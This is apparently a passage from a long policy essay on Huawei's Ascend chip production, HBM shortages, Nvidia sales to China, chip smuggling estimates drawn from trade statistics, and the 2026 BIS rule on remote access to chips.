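If Epoch's estimate is even roughly right, output nearly doubled and the headline forecast was wrong. Computing power rose by only about half, because a 950 has lower peak performance than a 910C. The forecast excluded smuggling, but removing the smuggled HBM from Epoch's estimate would still leave the total far above 300,000. The stockpile lasted longer than SemiAnalysis expected, and Huawei redesigned its chip.

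SemiAnalysis had thought slower types of memory unsuitable for running leading models at scale, but Huawei found a narrower use for them in the 950PR. It designed this chip for prefill, the stage in which a language model processes the whole prompt. The model then produces its answer piece by piece, which is called decode. Decode needs high bandwidth because it repeatedly reads the model's data from memory, whereas prefill does more calculation for each byte it reads. The 950PR has 1.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth, half that of the 910C, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. Huawei kept the faster memory for the 950DT. The 950 also uses smaller dies, two of about 400 mm² compared with the 910C's two of about 665 mm², which should improve SMIC's yield.

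The forecast for Chinese HBM looks better. Epoch's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is close to SemiAnalysis' 250,000, but the two are not independent because Epoch used SemiAnalysis' figures for CXMT's wafers. Both may be too high. Counterpoint Research said in July, in *CXMT's blockbuster debut in Shanghai sets stage for next test* (2026), that CXMT aimed to start producing HBM only at the end of the year. Downing (2026) says in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker was producing it in volume by late November.

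Downing also points out that Huawei ships what it calls its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. Huawei announced this memory on 18 September 2025, ten days after SemiAnalysis published its forecast (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*). The 950PR, which uses this memory, went on sale in March 2026. Epoch thinks the memory is closer to LPDDR, the kind used in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows the modules too far from the logic dies for HBM.

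Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, tested a 950PR that October and described its 128 gigabytes of memory as HBM. Huawei's software labels it HBM too, but that doesn't show how the memory was built. If Epoch is right, Huawei found a way to use less HBM, but if the memory really is HBM, Huawei has a much larger supply than SemiAnalysis forecast.

Shan and Patel do give evidence that supply is short. Only some dies and memory stacks meet Huawei's target specification, so Huawei sorts both by quality and pairs weaker memory with weaker dies, while Nvidia sorts only the dies. Shan and Patel also say that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company working with Huawei on software, cannot buy the compute it needs.

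Prices and Huawei's own comments also point to a shortage. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the indicated price of the 950DT rose by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than $37,000, as HBM costs rose sharply. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that at its September conference Huawei brought a training version of its next chip forward by three quarters but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. SemiAnalysis was right that memory would be scarce, but it underestimated how many chips Huawei could make despite the shortage.

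### Why McGuire thought Huawei could not catch Nvidia

In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, from October 2025, Schneider interviewed Chris McGuire, who had worked on technology policy at the State Department and the National Security Council. McGuire compared the total computing power of Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, which he calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the performance of each. Going by the companies' published roadmaps, Nvidia's chip of late 2027 would be 26 times as powerful as the one Huawei planned to release that year. At that ratio, Huawei would need to make about 200 million chips to match the 7 to 8 million McGuire assumed Nvidia would make in 2027.

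To convert this into wafers, McGuire assumed a fabrication yield of 30% and a packaging yield of 75%. He said Huawei would need 11 million wafers, while TSMC makes about 17 million a year of all kinds. His figure fits a wafer that holds about 80 dies and a chip that uses one, which gives 18 chips per wafer (80 × 0.30 × 0.75). He also assumed that Huawei would get half of the available capacity, so the total capacity needed would be 22 million wafers. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to reach 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027, or just under a million a year. Even if all of them went to Ascends, Huawei would have less than a tenth of the 11 million it needed.

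Some of these inputs are rough. McGuire assumed generous yields and treated every chip as its maker's best. Epoch later put Nvidia's lead in performance per chip at about 17.5 times in 2027, which would reduce the 200 million to roughly 130 million. The conclusion still holds because the gap is so large. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

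Schneider raised the CloudMatrix as an objection. McGuire replied that government analysts had already assumed China could join chips together without losing any performance. That assumption goes further than what Huawei has shown, but it doesn't change McGuire's total, because the more chips each system uses, the fewer systems Huawei can build.

McGuire's own calculation included limits on logic dies, but he credited Patel with identifying HBM as Huawei's biggest constraint. Schneider said Patel would accept an estimate of 600,000 to 700,000 chips. McGuire had been citing Bloomberg's report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026. Patel's closest figure was 653,000 910Cs for 2025, and his forecast for 2026 was less than half of that, so Schneider seems to have mixed up the years.

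### Whether the controls worked

On ChinaTalk in April 2025, Patel warned that Huawei would be able to increase production unless Washington improved its strategy. By September, SemiAnalysis had concluded that export controls were effectively limiting Chinese chip production, though it still expected SMIC to produce plenty of dies. The two positions are mostly compatible, because the warning assumed that HBM and equipment would keep arriving through loopholes, and SemiAnalysis believed the CoAsia route had since closed.

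But the figures SemiAnalysis published in April already implied that Huawei would face a shortage: 13 million memory stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, and CXMT a year away from useful volume. The emphasis changed more than the evidence did, and the recommendation stayed the same. In April, Patel argued for tighter controls because Huawei was escaping them, and in September he argued for maintaining and extending them because they were working.

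Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks people in this debate measure the export controls' success too narrowly. In Differentiated Understanding's *Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei*, a 2026 podcast interview, he accepts that the controls slowed Chinese production of advanced AI chips. He doubts they achieved what he considers their real purpose, holding back Chinese AI models. He puts the best Chinese models perhaps two or three months behind the American leaders and asks whether a gap that small matters.

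Triolo also argues that the controls strengthened the industries they were meant to hold back. American engineers had to leave Chinese fabs, and Chinese and Japanese toolmakers learned from the equipment left behind. Chinese AI companies had little reason to improve Huawei's software while they could buy Nvidia chips freely, but now they work on it closely. He counts China's restrictions on rare earths, which chip factories also need, as part of the harm caused by the controls. His firm advises companies affected by those restrictions, so he sees the damage firsthand but also has clients who want it to end.

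Huawei's record in 2026 supports part of Triolo's case. The 950PR is the sort of engineering workaround he describes, and Shan and Patel now call Huawei's software ecosystem "mature and well developed", whereas in 2025 Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek could not get acceptable performance from Huawei's chips. The controls' role in this progress is harder to judge, because Beijing was pursuing self-sufficiency before they began. The small gap between models is also weak evidence about Huawei's chips, since Triolo himself says Chinese companies can still rent Nvidia hardware abroad to train on.

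## Nvidia's sales, data centres and the growth of compute

Chinese companies can get Nvidia chips by buying the models Washington permits, smuggling the ones it doesn't, or renting chips in data centres abroad. ChinaTalk's October 2023 panel discussed all three within days of BIS tightening its thresholds. Schneider opened by calling it irresponsible to record so soon, and some of the panel's predictions turned out to be wrong.

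### The October 2023 thresholds

The new rule covered the slowed-down chips that Nvidia had been selling in China. According to the transcript, *New Export Controls!* (Pagoda Capital News, 2023), Patel called the rule "near perfect" and doubted that anyone could design a Chinese version with performance close to the original. O'Laughlin thought the rule was so hard to get around because it limited memory bandwidth.

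BIS had not limited memory bandwidth, and within months Nvidia took advantage of that with the H20. It has about a seventh of the computing power of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023, but six stacks of high-bandwidth memory to the H100's five. Patel was right that Nvidia couldn't offer full computing power under the rule. But he had also told the panel that running a finished model takes the best chips, just as training does, whereas the H20 is good at running finished models because of its memory bandwidth.

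Patel expected smugglers to get some chips into China, though not "billions of dollars worth every quarter". Schneider pointed out that Tencent, and perhaps even the Chinese army, could still train a model on Amazon's cloud. BIS left that gap open for three years.

### The Diffusion Rule and the Gulf

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to ration data-centre chips worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule put countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained shut out. All other countries faced caps equivalent to about 50,000 H100s each through 2027, with larger allowances for approved companies. A Malaysian company can buy chips for a Chinese tenant despite a ban on sales to China, but a cap on Malaysia limits how many it can buy.

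Patel discussed the rule in an emergency episode with Lennart Heim, Chris Miller and Jimmy Goodrich. Lawfare summarises the subject as who "does and doesn't get to build datacenters". SemiAnalysis' own article that month had the words "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears" in its title, which suggests he expected the rule to favour some American cloud companies over others. He evidently didn't object to rationing in principle, since his firm was recommending Biden-style diffusion rules in November 2026.

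The Diffusion Rule never took full effect. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same month, Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, a new Saudi AI company, and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus with American partners. The rule would have capped chip exports to both countries.

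In the Lawfare notes to ChinaTalk's episode on these deals, Schneider says he tried "to keep the GPUs in actual democracies". For Patel, the notes record only that he bonded with Nvidia's chief financial officer, not his position on policy. Heim was more positive about the Emirates on the show in August, because an American company such as Microsoft would run the data centres and sell access to them. That makes it harder to pass chips to China, but it doesn't address Schneider's concern about how much compute ends up in autocracies.

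### The H20 debate

The US government banned H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July. Trump first asked for 20% of the revenue from these sales, then agreed to 15% in August. Patel's panel discussed export controls that week, according to Lawfare, but the fullest argument came in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, with Heim and Miller.

Schneider began with the case against selling the chips to China. They would strengthen Chinese AI companies that compete with American ones, and China could use them for military work, intelligence or repression. In favour of selling, he said Nvidia's sales could take customers from Huawei and keep Chinese developers on CUDA, Nvidia's software. America might also gain some influence if others build on its technology.

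He also raised the technology writer Ben Thompson's argument that China would be less likely to invade Taiwan if it depended on chips made there. Schneider was unconvinced because he thought chips would be about the twelfth thing on a Chinese leader's mind when deciding whether to go to war.

Heim didn't think Nvidia's sales would hold Huawei back for long. SMIC improves its process by making phone chips, regardless of who supplies China's AI chips, and moving off CUDA takes a one-time effort that Google and others have already made. He was more concerned about the number of chips Nvidia could sell. He said it might sell a million H20s a year, five times the Commerce Department's low estimate of Huawei's output. Even by SemiAnalysis' much higher estimate, a million H20s would have roughly doubled China's supply.

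SemiAnalysis favoured a sliding scale, with Washington allowing better Nvidia chips into China only as Huawei's improved. This would let Nvidia compete for Chinese customers without giving them a sudden jump in capability. But it is hard to decide which chip is better, because the H20 has more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C (4 terabytes a second against 3.2) but much less computing power. A limit on quality also would not address Heim's concern about the number of chips.

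Chinese officials publicly warned that the H20 might contain a kill switch. Schneider thought the officials could be sincere, but he also saw an obvious bargaining move, since chip sales to China are easier to defend politically in Washington if China claims not to want the chips. He would have asked for more than money in return for the chips, or at least spent the money on drones for Taiwan or on export enforcement.

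Washington later also reopened sales of the much stronger H200, a change that IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* treats as a turning point. But *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026.

### What limits the growth of compute

According to Lawfare, the panel's review of 2024 covered the energy demands of data centres. Its February 2025 episode covered spending by the big cloud companies. Dylan Patel gave a fuller account in March 2026 on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. SemiAnalysis expected Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft to spend a combined $600 billion or so that year. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, calculated that this would rent almost 50 gigawatts of AI capacity for a year, but the United States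 was adding only about 20 gigawatts.

Patel said that much of the capital spending was for later years. Google's $180 billion, for example, included construction for 2027 and deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. Capital spending is therefore a poor measure of the compute available now, though it gives some indication of what is coming.

Latent Space summarises Patel's view that the growth of compute was limited by shortages of advanced chip packaging in 2023 and of data centres and power in 2024 and 2025, and is limited by factory capacity from 2026. The factory shortage includes memory, which LongPort reports he estimated would take 30% of the technology giants' capital spending in 2026. Patel expects the hardest limit after 2028 to be ASML, which makes fewer than 100 EUV machines a year, rather than power.

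His best evidence of scarcity is the rental price of old chips. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years. If newer chips were plentiful, he said, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 might fetch $1 in 2026 and 70 cents in 2027. Instead, AI companies were signing two- or three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour. They can't get enough new chips, and better models now produce more valuable work on the old ones.

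This counts against Trump's description of the H20 as obsolete. It also slightly weakens Patel's case for controlling equipment before chips, which assumes that chips quickly lose their usefulness.

By October 2026, SemiAnalysis was forecasting another 50 gigawatts of data centres in 2027 and saying the shortage "could move to chips". In November the firm called a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas the biggest single risk to American construction. Local politics can delay data centres even if Patel is right that engineers can solve the power problem.

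Schneider makes a related argument in his 2026 interview with Mallaby. He expects China and the United States to become roughly equal in data and algorithms, so compute will determine how much AI each can use in the long run. He puts the rest of the world's compute advantage over China at ten or twelve to one, including access to cloud computing, and says ChinaTalk calculated those figures itself. SemiAnalysis comes up only as the origin of the word "tokenomics".

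Schneider also said that serving a model to customers takes far more compute than training it. Patel had made the same point to him in October 2023, when he said that GPT-4 trained on about 20,000 GPUs while Microsoft's Copilot would need hundreds of thousands. Many people in the industry say this, so their agreement doesn't prove that Patel influenced Schneider. On Patel's account, the ratio might last because China can't buy the EUV machines he expects to limit growth.

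### How many restricted chips reached China

*Jensen out* (Fried, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026. He was back within weeks. On the day he resigned, Patel and colleagues claimed that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The figure excludes chips, such as the H20, that Nvidia designed to comply with export controls. It comes from a model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, and their article gives no dates for the shipments.

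Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) published some of the evidence, drawn from trade statistics, in *No Red Flags* on 4 December. Taiwan records exports by destination, while China records imports by where they were made. If a Taiwanese factory ships a server to Malaysia and someone sends it on to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China.

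That gap shows only that servers pass through other countries, which is often legal. The customs code also covers ordinary servers, which China may buy freely. Nanos and colleagues therefore calculated the average value per unit of the Malaysian and Indonesian shipments. It was between $350,000 and $450,000, about the price of a server with eight top Nvidia chips and far more than an ordinary server costs. The average also jumped in 2026 and passed that of servers going to the United States. They estimate that the trade is worth at least about $11 billion for the year.

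The price evidence is good, but it doesn't distinguish smuggled servers from licensed ones. At eight chips per server and $400,000 per server, the 40,000 H200s in Grunewald's estimate would account for about $2 billion if they all came this way. Nanos and colleagues call the public statistics "infallible", which is much too strong.

The table estimates how much of the 1.5 gigawatts the public evidence could account for. The estimates use 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, except for the Bangkok figure, which is Grunewald's own.

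| Evidence | Amount | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis' total | Not published | More than 1,500 MW |
| Trade statistics for 2026 | $11 billion, or about 220,000 chips | 310 MW |
| Shipments through Chinese companies, reported by The Information | 240,000 chips | 340 MW |
| Servers reportedly sent to OBON, a Bangkok company | $2.5 billion | More than 100 MW |
| Megaspeed's chips that Nvidia could not find at first | 50,000 chips | 70 MW |

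These cases may overlap, and some of the chips in the last two rows may never have reached China. Even if all the chips did and no cases overlapped, the total would be a little over half of SemiAnalysis' figure. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source, but keep the details for paying clients. So it looks likely that hundreds of megawatts of chips were smuggled, but the 1.5-gigawatt estimate depends on data that outsiders can't check. Either way, Patel was too optimistic in 2023, because $11 billion a year is almost $3 billion a quarter.

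Nvidia's replies address particular customers more than the total. Huang said in 2025 that he saw no evidence of diversion. Later that year, Nvidia audited Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented chips to Alibaba and others, and located about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had imported. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of them, according to Grunewald. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia also says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips afterwards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*).

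Nanos and colleagues take a reported halt in Nvidia server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries as a sign that the company knows the risk. But new American rules in November required licences for such shipments, so Nvidia may only have been complying with them.

Grunewald separately estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. This supports the claim that the leaks are large, but it doesn't confirm SemiAnalysis' figure because it includes rented chips. ChinaTalk published its own investigation of Nvidia smuggling in August 2025, well before any of these estimates.

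### Renting chips abroad

Renting was generally legal until November 2026. After the H20 ban, Alibaba and ByteDance trained more of their models in Singapore, Malaysia and nearby countries, according to a Financial Times report that TechSpot summarises. BIS could have attached conditions to chip exports to prevent this but had not, as Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out, probably because officials didn't yet see remote access as an urgent threat.

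In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud computing, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill had not become law when BIS issued its own rule, which took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

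The rule has two main parts, as Morrison Foerster explain:

- Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world outside the United States, needs a licence if they know it will provide significant compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is 12 million units of BIS's performance measure, added up across linked sites.
- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the final customer is, unless the recipient belongs to an American company.

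An H100 scores about 15,800 on the BIS measure, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. They would use about one megawatt, a tiny fraction of what a modern training cluster uses. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, until mid-February 2027.

A week earlier, Patel and colleagues had defended letting Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, partly because the companies could be monitored and cut off. They also said that renting gives those companies slightly less reason to use Huawei's chips, and that American start-ups benefit from the open research Chinese labs publish. Heim had made much the same case on ChinaTalk in August 2025, in an episode without Patel. ChinaTalk does not appear to have released an episode on the November events, and Patel made his argument in SemiAnalysis' newsletter.

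Supporters of the rule see renting as a way of evading the controls. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule and said it closed a loophole that China had exploited for years, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). In June he and Josh Gottheimer had introduced a bill to let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes Gottheimer as saying that China should not escape the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy".

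Washington would hardly need that bill if it already knew enough about what Chinese customers were doing. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in third countries because American intelligence agencies have less access there than in the United States. Cutting off a customer also does nothing about models it has already trained and copied back to China. SemiAnalysis's argument is therefore strongest for data centres in the United States, which Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may still legally build and use from abroad.

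The new restrictions are already affecting the market in Southeast Asia. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have suspended loans for related projects. In *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), Yang, who runs The Information's Asia bureau, discusses why DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, now have more money than they can spend on compute.
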